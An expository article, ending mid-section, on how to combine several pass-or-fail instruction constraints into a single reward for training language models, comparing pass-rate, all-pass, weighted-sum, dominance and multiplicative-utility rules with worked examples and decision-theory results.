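# Combining Many Constraints into One Reward: Sums, All-or-Nothing Rules, Partial Orders and Vectors

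## How a list of constraints becomes one reward

Reward aggregation combines several judgements of one response into a single number for training a machine-learning system. Designers need it when a response, plan or action must meet several requirements but the training method accepts only one score. Decision analysis, the study of choosing among options with different strengths and weaknesses, addressed the same problem long before language models existed and supplies most of the theory. The recent measurements come largely from language models, because users often give them several instructions at once and programs can check many of those instructions automatically.

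The training method is usually reinforcement learning. A system produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's policy to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The policy is the rule that sets the probability of each possible behaviour. A language model is itself a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) states the goal of training as maximising the expected reward, which is the average reward over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them. Success or failure on individual instructions affects this average only through the reward. If two responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the reward gives the algorithm no basis for favouring either.

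### From checks to a vector

A constraint is a requirement that a response either meets or fails. A short program can check some constraints, such as "only answer with yes or no" or a demand to mention a certain word at least three times, both examples from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025). *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built on such checks. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of instruction, including word limits and a required language. No simple program can check for a warm tone, so developers ask a second language model, the judge, whether the response has one. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check length and format and a judge model to check style and coherence. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren,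 He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with a trained classifier that outputs the probability that a response meets the constraint, so a result can be 0.7 as well as 0 or 1.

Even the programs make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues point out that a check for an exact closing line fails a response that puts the line in bold type. Their more lenient check, which also tries the response with its first line removed, can pass a response that breaks its word limit. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) audited about 56,000 failures from an earlier round of program checks and flagged a tenth of them as discrepancies. The most common cause was a closing note, such as a remark that the essay avoids the letter "j" after an essay without a single "j".

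A response's satisfaction vector has one entry per constraint, in a fixed order. Each entry is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 if it does not. An aggregation rule is a function that turns this vector into one number.

Suppose a user asks for a summary that must be under 100 words, be in French and name its source. Response A is a short French summary that doesn't name the source, so its vector is (1, 1, 0). Response B names the source but is 150 words of English, so its vector is (0, 0, 1). Response C is short but is in English and doesn't name the source, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for three computer programs and three tests.

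### Scoring the three summaries

The pass-rate reward is the fraction of constraints met. A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/3 each. B and C meet different constraints but get the same reward, a problem that *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls reward ambiguity.

The all-pass reward is the product of the entries, so it is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. All three summaries get 0. With three constraints, there are eight possible satisfaction vectors, but the pass rate takes only four values and the all-pass reward only two. With eight constraints, there are 256 vectors, and the pass rate takes nine values while the all-pass reward still takes two.

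Both rules are used today. Ren and colleagues average the results over the constraints. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an all-or-nothing reward for conversations in which a simulated user adds and revises instructions. The response earns 1 only if a judge finds that it satisfies every instruction in force at that point.

A designer who cares more about one constraint than another can use a weighted sum. With weights of 0.2 for length, 0.2 for language and 0.6 for the source, A scores 0.4, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.2, so B now ranks first. The weights set how much success on one constraint makes up for failure on another. They make sense only under certain conditions. The main one is that when responses differ on only some constraints, their ranking does not depend on how the others turned out.

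Responses can also be compared without giving them numbers. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. A dominates C because both are short and neither names the source, but only A is in French. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better on length and language and B is better on the source. The same is true of B and C, since C is shorter and B names the source. Two responses are incomparable when each is better than the other on some constraint, which is different from being judged equally good. Dominance therefore ranks only one pair here, A over C. The pass rate ranks A over both C and B, because A meets more constraints than either.

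### What a training algorithm does with the scores

In group-relative training, the algorithm draws several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest. The standard version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it applies the same advantage to every word of a response.

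For a group of A, B and C, the pass-rate advantages are about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The update pushes B down as hard as C, although B is the only summary that names its source. Under the all-pass rule, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

Now let the policy also produce D, a short French summary that names its source.

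| Response | Satisfaction vector | Pass-rate reward | Advantage | All-pass reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1/3 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |

Both rewards push D up the most, but they treat A differently. The pass-rate reward makes A more likely, while the all-pass reward makes it less likely, pushing it down exactly as much as C. It is debatable whether A should be encouraged, because the summary is the nearest miss in the group but still fails the user's request.

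Other methods learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, each response has a score s that measures how much more likely the current policy makes it than a frozen reference model does. The loss for a pair is log(1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected))), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The loss doesn't use the size of the reward, so an aggregation rule affects DPO only by determining which pairs go into the training data and which response in each pair is chosen. From A, B and C, the pass rate produces two pairs, A over B and A over C. Dominance produces only A over C, and the all-pass rule produces none.

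### Two ways of reporting success

The same two formulas also measure how well a finished model follows instructions. Complete satisfaction is the percentage of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. The other usual measure is the fraction of constraints met, averaged over a test set. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it followed 83.6% of individual instructions and met all of them on 76.9% of prompts. The two figures were close because each prompt had only a few instructions.

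As lists get longer, the gap widens between the share of constraints a model meets and the share of responses that meet every constraint. Vasileva tested 15 models on lists of one to twelve constraints, all checked by program. At eight constraints, the models met about 41% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of responses met all eight. This is mostly because failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each one multiply. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of eight constraints would meet all eight only 43% of the time. The strongest model in the test, GPT-5.5, met 79.8% of constraints across all list lengths and every constraint on 64.2% of prompts. The difficulty also arises outside artificial lists. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several turns, the best of 14 models met every constraint on 48.4%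 of the tasks that a program could check, and the average was 25.1%.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between two models. In Vasileva's results, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1%. But Llama met every constraint in only 12.4% of responses, compared with 39.4% for Gemini, because Gemini's failures were concentrated in fewer responses. Gemini is the much better choice for anyone who needs every constraint met, even though it met a smaller fraction of them overall.

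### Why the choice of rule matters

There is a simple argument that the choice of rule should make little difference to training. A response that meets every constraint gets the highest possible score under the pass rate, any weighted sum with positive weights, and the all-pass rule. It also dominates every response that fails any constraint. D is the best summary under all of these rules. A learner that could inspect every possible response and pick the one with the highest reward would choose a response like D under any of them.

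In real training, however, the algorithm uses only the handful of responses that the current policy produces. Early in training, most of these are partial successes like A, B and C, which is where the rules differ. Yamashita and colleagues measured how often this matters on three sets of prompts, using small models that had not yet received the training under study. They counted the groups of responses in which the rewards were not all equal, since only those groups can change the policy.

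| Prompts | Groups with a signal, all-pass | Groups with a signal, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| IFM5 (one to five constraints) | 17.7% | 47.7% |
| MulDimIF (constraints of varied kinds) | 43.0% | 74.8% |
| MathIF (mathematics problems with added constraints) | 26.4% | 75.5% |

On MathIF, where a correct answer counts as one more constraint, nearly three quarters of the groups have no effect on the policy under the all-pass reward. These figures measure how often there is a signal, not whether it is a good one. Some of the rankings the pass rate adds are sound, such as A over C, but it also ranks A over B, though no check has established that A is better. That ranking could do harm, because if training makes the policy less likely to name the source in its summaries, it may take longer to come across D.

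The argument from a shared best response also holds only if some response meets every constraint, and the instructions in a list can easily conflict. Zhou and colleagues had to filter out illogical combinations when they assembled their prompts. Vasileva drew sets at random from 36 types of constraint and estimated that the share failing a compatibility test rose from about 32% for sets of four to about 82% for sets of eight. Many of those constraints are puzzle-like, such as requiring sentence lengths to form a palindrome, so ordinary requests must clash less often.

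The difference shows up if we change the running example so that the source has an English title and the language check rejects any response containing an English word. Any response that names the source then fails the language check, so D is no longer possible. The best possible summaries are A, (1, 1, 0), and a new response E, (1, 0, 1), which is short and gives the English title.

Under the all-pass rule, A, C and E all get 0, as would a page of random letters. Every policy earns the same average reward, so training has no signal to learn from. The pass rate ties A and E at 2/3, above C. The weights used earlier give E 0.8 and A 0.4, but other weights would reverse the order. Dominance ranks both A and E above C and leaves A and E incomparable. Here the choice of rule determines which summary the user gets, and further training won't make the rules agree.

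Models respond to conflicting constraints in regular ways. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts whose constraints provably cannot all hold, for instance a ban on the letter "e" together with a required word that contains it. When a banned letter clashed with required words, the models kept the required words 73% to 100% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of prompts with conflicting instructions, found that models were more likely to follow a conflicting constraint if it came later in the prompt. Neither result shows which reward produced the habit, and a user might well want the opposite priority. An all-pass reward could not teach either priority, because it gives every response to these prompts a zero.

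## Ranking responses by a weighted sum

A model can learn such a priority from a weighted sum. If the required word has a larger weight than the letter ban, a response that includes the word but breaks the ban scores higher than one that does the reverse. But weights cannot express every preference. Their limits are easiest to see without randomness, when every response is finished, the designer knows its satisfaction vector, and only the ranking matters.

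Conjoint measurement, a theory that economists and psychologists developed in the 1960s, covers this case. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple-criteria decision making), by Bouyssou and Pirlot, sets out its central model, the additive value function. Each attribute i of an option has its own value function vᵢ, and option x is at least as good as option y exactly when v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ). A pass-or-fail constraint has only two levels, so its value function v has only two values, and the constraint's weight is their difference, v(1) − v(0).

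### What a weight means

With the earlier weights of 0.2 for length, 0.2 for language and 0.6 for the source, naming the source makes up for failing both other constraints, so B ranks above A. A designer might adopt the pass-rate reward to avoid choosing weights, but it weights all constraints equally. Passing one constraint therefore makes up for failing any other one, but not for failing two.

Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute is more important. A weight measures the value of a particular improvement, so it depends on where the improvement starts. Cutting a summary from 110 words to under 100 is worth much less than cutting it from 5,000. The length check gives both failures a zero, so a single weight has to cover every degree of failure. A sensible designer would set that weight by looking at the failures the model produces.

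Decision analysts often use swing weighting to get weights from a user. The analyst describes a response that fails every constraint and asks which single failure the user would most like to fix. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the user scores the other swings relative to it. If the source gets 100 points and length and language get 33 each, dividing by the total of 166 gives weights of roughly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. These weights imply that the user prefers B to A, which the analyst can check by asking. If the user prefers A, they have overrated the source or underrated the other two.

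People find it hard to judge whether one swing is worth three times another. An alternative is to ask how much of something that varies continuously, such as money, they would trade for each swing. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a consultant choosing an office would pay about $250 more a month to go from no facilities to a telephone and fax. For summaries, the user could say how many extra seconds they would wait for each fix. These answers can also be wrong because cognitive biases affect trade-off judgements.

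### Preferential independence

A weighted sum can reproduce a ranking only if every group of constraints is preferentially independent in that ranking. A group is preferentially independent if, whenever one pattern of results on the group is at least as good as another for one fixed set of results on the remaining constraints, it is at least as good for every such set. Any weighted sum satisfies this condition because the results that two responses share add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) describes preferential independence as the absence of synergy between attributes.

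A designer can test the condition by taking two responses that agree on some constraints, changing those shared results in the same way for both, and checking whether the preference between them stays the same. Suppose one constraint is to include a table and another is to caption the table. A caption improves a response that has a table, but is useless or confusing in a response without one. A weighted sum can't represent this preference because it adds the same amount for a caption whether or not there is a table.

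Either-or requirements cause the same trouble. Suppose a recipe must give its oven temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, with a separate check for each. Adding Fahrenheit improves a recipe with no temperature but not one that already gives Celsius, so the Fahrenheit weight would have to be positive in the first case and zero in the second. Some requirements matter only if the response meets another. For example, neat formatting may have some value in a correct solution to a mathematics problem and none in a wrong one. In a strict priority order, by contrast, formatting breaks ties between equally correct answers, and weights of 2 for correctness and 1 for formatting reproduce that order. The all-pass rule also violates preferential independence, because meeting one more constraint counts only if the response already meets all the others.

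A weighted sum can fail to match a user's preferences even when each constraint, tested separately, is always worth meeting. Suppose the user reads French easily and English slowly, and so cares more about the source than about length in a French summary, but more about length in an English one. The user prefers C, the short English summary, to B, the long English one with its source, which requires a larger weight for length than for the source. The user also prefers a long French summary with its source, (0, 1, 1), to A, (1, 1, 0), which requires a larger weight for the source than for length, so no set of weights fits both preferences.

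Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate such a failure with a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They report that many authors blame these failures on a poor choice of attributes, and in constraint lists this is often easy to fix. The designer can replace the two table checks with one that scores 0 for no table, 0.6 for a bare table and 1 for a captioned one, and can use a single temperature check that accepts either unit. The slow reader of English is a harder case, because merging length, language and source into one item would leave nothing to add up and would require a separate value for each of its eight levels.

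### The additive value theorem

Preferential independence is necessary for a sum to work, and the additive value theorem gives conditions under which it is also sufficient. The person must be able to compare every pair of options, and the comparisons must be transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. At least three attributes must affect the ranking. If the attributes also vary finely enough, preferential independence guarantees value functions whose sum reproduces the ranking. These functions are unique except for the choice of a zero for each and a common unit for all of them. With only two attributes, the theorem requires a further condition.

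"Finely enough" can be made precise in two ways. Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, takes the topological route, which assumes continuity, meaning that attributes vary without gaps and preferences don't jump. The algebraic route assumes restricted solvability, meaning that if an option is better than x at one level of an attribute and worse than x at another, some level makes it exactly as good as x. A further condition, called Archimedean, rules out differences in value so large that no number of smaller ones could add up to them. Wakker (1988), *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues that the algebraic route is preferable, although the topological one was more customary. The theorem reached applied decision analysis through a 1976 textbook, whose manuscript is Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision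 Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

The algebraic proof resembles measuring length with a ruler. It uses an improvement on one attribute as the unit and finds a change on a second attribute that exactly offsets it. Repeating this marks off equal steps of value along the second attribute, and those steps then measure the first. Solvability ensures that an exactly offsetting change always exists.

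This procedure breaks down for pass-or-fail constraints because each has only one swing, from fail to pass. A response can't partly name a source to match the exact value of writing in French. Abdellaoui and Gonzales consider solvability questionable even for attributes such as the number of rooms in a flat, and constraints with only two levels are the extreme case. Only special rankings satisfy it, such as ranking by pass rate, where all swings are equal.

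Pass-or-fail constraints also rule out a shortcut for checking preferential independence, which must hold for every group of constraints. Twelve constraints form 4,094 groups, leaving out the empty group and the full one. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that, with continuity, it is enough to test a chain of overlapping pairs, which takes eleven tests for twelve attributes. This fails even for three pass-or-fail constraints, a, b and c. Suppose ab means a response that meets only a and b, and the ranking from worst to best is: nothing, b, c, a, ab, bc, ac, abc. The pairs a and b, and b and c, both pass the test. But a ranks above c, while bc ranks above ab, so the preference between a and c depends on whether b is met.

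Even when suitable weights exist, the ranking does not determine them. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 rank all eight possible summaries exactly as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 do. Both sets give DPO the same preference pairs, but they lead to different updates in group-relative training. In the group of A, B, C and the fully successful D, B's advantage is +0.17 with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and +0.72 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A designer who has only users' rankings has no grounds for choosing between those updates.

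### Four constraints and five

With pass-or-fail constraints, ranking responses is mathematically the same as ranking events by probability. An event is a set of possible outcomes, a response corresponds to the set of constraints it meets, and the constraints' weights correspond to the outcomes' probabilities. In 1931 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked whether a condition equivalent to preferential independence was enough to guarantee that numerical probabilities exist that match the ranking. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it is enough with up to four outcomes but not with five, as Conder and Slinko (2004) recount in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. The same holds for constraints, provided that meeting an additional one always improves a response.

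The counterexample uses five constraints, a to e, and four comparisons. In the last column, each letter stands for that constraint's weight.

| Worse response | Better response | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| d | ac | d < a + c |
| bc | ad | b + c < a + d |
| ae | cd | a + e < c + d |
| acd | be | a + c + d < b + e |

The left-hand sides and the right-hand sides each add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e. Any weights that satisfied all four rows would make this sum smaller than itself, so no such weights exist. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) gives the same comparisons with the letters renamed. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) reverses all four and adds them to reach the same contradiction.

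The four comparisons must also fit into a complete ranking of all 32 possible responses that satisfies preferential independence. We can build one by giving a, b, c, d and e the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 and ranking the responses by their scores. The two responses in each row of the table then tie, at 7, 9, 12 and 14 points, and we break each tie in the direction the table gives. The five other ties are each one of the first three rows with the same constraint or constraints added to both sides, such as bd against abc, so we break them in the same direction as that row. The ranking satisfies preferential independence because results that two responses share never affect their order, but no weights reproduce it.

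Preferential independence doesn't detect the problem because it links each comparison only to those made by adding the same elements to both sides or removing them from both. For example, it requires anyone who ranks d below ac to rank bd below abc, but it doesn't restrict how the first row of the table combines with the other three.

### The cancellation condition

The missing condition is cancellation, which the logician Dana Scott put into its standard form in 1964. It applies to any two lists of responses, X₁ to Xₘ and Y₁ to Yₘ, with repeats allowed, such that each constraint is met equally often in both lists. If every X is at most as good as the Y in the same position, cancellation requires every such pair to be tied. Scott's theorem, as van Eijck and Renne state it, covers rankings that compare every pair of responses, put no response below one that meets no constraints, and put a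 response that meets all of them strictly above one that meets none. Non-negative weights can reproduce such a ranking if and only if cancellation holds for lists of every length.

The table violates cancellation with lists of length four. In each column, a, c and d succeed twice and b and e succeed once, so under cancellation the right-hand response cannot be better in every row, but it is. Cancellation for lists of length two implies preferential independence, and for lists of length three it implies transitivity.

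Cancellation is sufficient because each comparison is a linear inequality in the weights. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that Scott's proof uses a hyperplane-separation theorem, a geometric result about when a flat surface can divide two sets of points. It implies that a finite set of such inequalities has a solution unless some of them add up to a contradiction, and cancellation rules out exactly those contradictions.

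Checking by hand whether a weighted sum fits a ranking is impractical when there are many constraints. With five constraints, any ranking that no sum fits contains a contradiction made of four distinct comparisons. With six, the search for a contradiction may have to go up to five comparisons, and Conder and Slinko found rankings with seven constraints whose smallest contradiction needs seven. No fixed limit works for every number of constraints. A computer can avoid this search by using linear programming, a standard method for solving many linear inequalities at once, to look for weights that fit the ranking.

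For constraints, cancellation is better understood as a test of whether a sum fits a person's ranking than as a standard of rationality. Snow points out that Scott never explained why anyone should count how often each item appears on each side, and supplies a reason for probabilities. Someone who violates cancellation and bets on the event they consider likelier in each pair expects more wins than the rejected events would bring, even though the chosen and rejected events must win equally often. That argument doesn't carry over to a user who receives one summary at a time and has a considered preference in each pair.

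### When a sum is close enough

A designer can look for weights without a complete ranking of the responses. Nobody ranks 32 responses, let alone the 4,096 possible with twelve constraints. In a procedure Bouyssou and Pirlot describe, the designer turns each comparison people have made into an inequality, then uses linear programming to look for weights that satisfy them all. There may be none, for example because people contradict themselves. The designer can then ask people to reconsider some answers or accept the weights that violate the fewest inequalities.

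In the five-constraint counterexample, the closest sum gets only one of the 496 pairs among the 32 responses wrong. Its weights of 20, 38, 50, 69 and 98 reproduce the first three rows of the table but reverse the fourth, giving acd 139 points and be 136. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) shows that larger problems can be worse. With five constraints, some sum always avoids reversing any preference but leaves a few ties. With six, Conder and Slinko's computer search found 5,202 rankings for which every sum reverses at least one preference. Even so, a designer working from a few hundred noisy judgements is unlikely to notice such violations.

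Failures of preferential independence matter more in practice, and how much they distort the ranking depends on the size of the interaction. If a sum comes within some margin of the true value of every response, it can misorder only pairs whose true values differ by less than twice that margin. Suppose a table with a caption is worth 1, a table without one is worth 0.6, and a response without a table is worth 0 whether or not it has a caption. The best-fitting sum, by least squares, gives the table a weight of 0.8 and the caption 0.2. With a constant of −0.1 added, which doesn't affect the ranking, it misses each of the four values by 0.1. It correctly ranks the captioned table first and the bare table second, but it puts a caption without a table above a response with neither, though both are worth 0.

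How much harm this does in training depends on which responses the policy produces. If some of the sampled responses contain tables, they outscore those with a caption but no table, and training favours them. If none do, the responses differ on these two constraints only in whether they have a caption, so training makes stray captions more common. The same can happen with difficult mathematics problems when the reward adds points for formatting to points for correctness. As long as no sampled solution is correct, the formatting points train the model to format wrong answers neatly.

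## Uncertain results: independence tests for sums and products

The rankings so far compared single responses, but a trained policy can give different responses to the same prompt. One summary may name its source and the next may not. A policy is therefore a gamble, meaning a probability distribution over satisfaction vectors, and a reward used to compare policies has to rank gambles correctly. A weighted sum can rank all individual responses correctly and still rank gambles incorrectly.

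Suppose a meeting invitation must state the time and the place. Policy X includes both in half of its invitations and neither in the rest. Policy Y always includes exactly one, choosing the time or the place with equal probability. Each constraint is met 50% of the time under either policy, so the pass-rate reward averages 0.5 for both. Unequal weights don't separate the policies, because with weights w₁ and w₂ both average (w₁ + w₂)/2. But X satisfies both constraints in 50% of its invitations, while Y never does.

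Anyone sending invitations would probably want X, since a time without a place is of little use. For the recipe with separate checks for Celsius and Fahrenheit, Y is better because all its recipes are usable, whereas half of X's give no temperature. If the two constraints are to correct two unrelated spelling mistakes, the policies may be equally good. A weighted sum rates the policies as equally good in all three cases.

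### Additive independence

The standard theory of choice among gambles is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s. If a person's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function exists whose average ranks the gambles as the person does. Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe how to measure this function. The analyst gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

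These answers can distinguish the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which a ranking of summaries could not do. A user is offered a gamble in exchange for B, the long English summary that names its source, and the gamble yields either a summary that meets every constraint or one that fails them all. With the first set of weights, the user would accept if the chance of the fully successful summary were above 60%. With the second set, it would have to be above 80%.

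A weighted sum is justified for gambles if the constraints are additively independent, meaning that preferences depend only on each constraint's chance of success, not on which constraints succeed together. Peter Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defines this condition as indifference between certain pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair is a coin toss between two responses, and the other is the same toss after the responses swap their results on some of the constraints. For example, swapping the second results of (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which turns policy X into policy Y. If the person is indifferent to every such swap, the utility of a response is a sum with one term per constraint. Fishburn observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often without stating it.

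Fishburn's theorem places no restriction on the attributes, so, unlike the additive value theorem, it covers constraints with only two levels. With gambles, the analyst can vary the probabilities instead of the attributes.

The condition is also necessary. If pᵢ is the probability that a response meets constraint i, the expected value of a weighted sum is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For given weights and probabilities, the expected reward is therefore the same whether failures tend to occur together or apart.

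That difference can be large. If eight constraints each have a 90% chance of success, the rate of complete satisfaction is 90% when all the failures fall on the same responses, 43% when failures are independent, as calculated earlier, and 20% when no response fails more than one constraint. The pass-rate reward averages 0.9 in all three cases. Vasileva's comparison of Llama and Gemini is a less clear-cut example from real models.

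### What half a success is worth

With two constraints, we can write down every possible utility function. Let u₁ and u₂ be 1 for a constraint the response meets and 0 for one it fails. Give a response that fails both a utility of 0 and one that meets both a utility of 1. Let k₁ be the utility of meeting only the first constraint and k₂ that of meeting only the second. Then

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

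The last term contributes only when the response meets both constraints. The first two terms then contribute k₁ + k₂, and the last adds 1 − k₁ − k₂, bringing the total to 1.

A policy's average for this utility is k₁p₁ + k₂p₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)p₁₂, where p₁₂ is the probability that a response meets both constraints. Policy X has p₁₂ = 0.5 and scores 0.5. Policy Y has p₁₂ = 0 and scores (k₁ + k₂)/2, so X is better exactly when k₁ + k₂ is less than 1. The table uses illustrative utilities for the three examples.

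| Task | k₁ and k₂ | Utility of a response | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation with time and place | 0.1 | 0.1u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.8u₁u₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two unrelated spelling mistakes | 0.5 | 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Temperature in either unit | 1 | u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

The weighted sum is the case k₁ + k₂ = 1, and the all-pass reward is the case k₁ = k₂ = 0. Two designers who disagree about which to use therefore disagree about how much a partial success is worth, and they can ask the user. For example, would the user rather have an invitation with the time but no place, or a 20% chance of a complete invitation and an 80% chance of a useless one? People find such questions hard and their answers will be rough, but they are enough to distinguish a value of 0.1 from one of 0.5.

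Ranking finished responses cannot settle this, because whenever k₁ and k₂ are equal and strictly between 0 and 1, the ranking is the same: responses that meet both constraints come first, then those that meet one, then those that meet neither. The pass rate gives this ranking whether meeting only one constraint is worth 0.1 or 0.9.

A company that serves thousands of users can predict its overall results and has little reason to fear bad luck, but it still has to decide what a half-complete invitation is worth. Over a thousand invitations, X produces about 500 complete ones and 500 useless ones, while Y produces a thousand half-complete ones.

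### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for sums comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum of people's utilities without assuming that utilities should be added. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the premises of this aggregation theorem. Each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking both follow expected utility theory. The overall ranking also satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, which applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Overall utility is then the sum of the individual utilities, each measured on a suitable scale.

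*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states a version for reinforcement learning with a weaker premise, Pareto indifference, which requires the overall ranking to rank two gambles equally if every individual is indifferent between them. The result is still a weighted sum plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation, but the weights need not be positive. For example, the overall ranking can give negative weight to a sociopath's preferences.

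The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which implies that a gamble's overall value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two gambles gives each individual the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles, and by expected utility theory its overall value is the average of the two overall values. The function from individual expected utilities to overall value therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

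The machine-learning paper *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) cites the result when discussing a baseline that simply adds reward functions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves an analogous theorem for reinforcement learning with several reward functions. It needed a separate proof because the original theorem can fail in this setting, where the set of possible outcomes may be infinite and the only gambles considered are those that some policy can produce.

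To apply the argument to constraints, we can replace each person with a constraint whose utility is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Pareto indifference then requires that two policies be equally good whenever, for each constraint, both are equally likely to meet it. This requirement is additive independence, so the theorem gives no separate reason to accept additive independence. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* (Keeney, 1974) notes how close Harsanyi's result is to Fishburn's. Keeney calls the decisive premise "apparently innocuous" and attributes its power to the assumption that the balance of utilities among individuals is unimportant.

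Pareto indifference is plausible for people because their interests are separate. If policies X and Y are equally good for everyone they affect, it is hard to find anyone with a reason to prefer X. But the reader of an invitation needs the time and the place together, so X is better for that reader even though each constraint is equally likely to be met under both policies. The constraints describe what one person wants, and that person need not value them separately. Pareto indifference therefore fails here, while the expected-utility premises can stay.

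Harsanyi's argument is stronger when the constraints belong to different people. Suppose a report must contain a chart for the finance team and a parts list for the engineers, and each team reads only its own part. Someone who values equality can still object that X always treats the two teams alike, while Y always serves one and fails the other. Greaves lists this concern among the reasons philosophers have given for rejecting the ex ante Pareto principle. Pitis adds that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, though a designer can often settle these by measuring how often the policy meets each constraint. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each team gets. Keeney assigns that judgement either to an outside decision-maker or to the group itself.

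### The multiplicative form

With three or more constraints, utility independence is a weaker condition than additive independence that still keeps the number of questions manageable. A group of constraints is utility independent if preferences between gambles over its results don't depend on the fixed results for the remaining constraints. Preferential independence is the special case where the results being compared are certain.

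For a single pass-or-fail constraint, utility independence requires only that passing be an improvement in every situation, because gambles on the constraint differ only in the probability of passing. The condition is more demanding for groups of two or more constraints. For example, a user who prefers gamble X to gamble Y on length and language when the summary names its source must also prefer X to Y when it doesn't.

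When every group is utility independent, the utility function has what decision analysts call the multiplicative form:

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Here kᵢ is the utility of a response that meets only constraint i, and it must be positive. We choose K so that a response that meets every constraint has a utility of 1, which requires 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)…(1 + Kkₙ). As Keeney explains, if the kᵢ add up to 1, K is 0 and the utility is an ordinary weighted sum. Otherwise, K is the nonzero solution greater than −1.

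1 + KU equals 1 for a response that fails every constraint, and each satisfied constraint multiplies it by that constraint's fixed factor. Each success raises the value of the others when K is positive, as with the time and place of a meeting, and lowers it when K is negative, as with a temperature given in two units. For two constraints, Kk₁k₂ equals 1 − k₁ − k₂, which gives the earlier formula.

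Suppose there are three constraints and meeting any one alone is worth 0.2. Then K solves 1 + K = (1 + 0.2K)³. Expanding the cube and dividing out the solution K = 0 leaves K² + 15K − 50 = 0, whose relevant solution is about 2.81. Meeting each constraint multiplies 1 + KU by about 1.56, so the utility U is 0.20 for one constraint, 0.51 for two and 1.00 for three. The successive gains are 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49.

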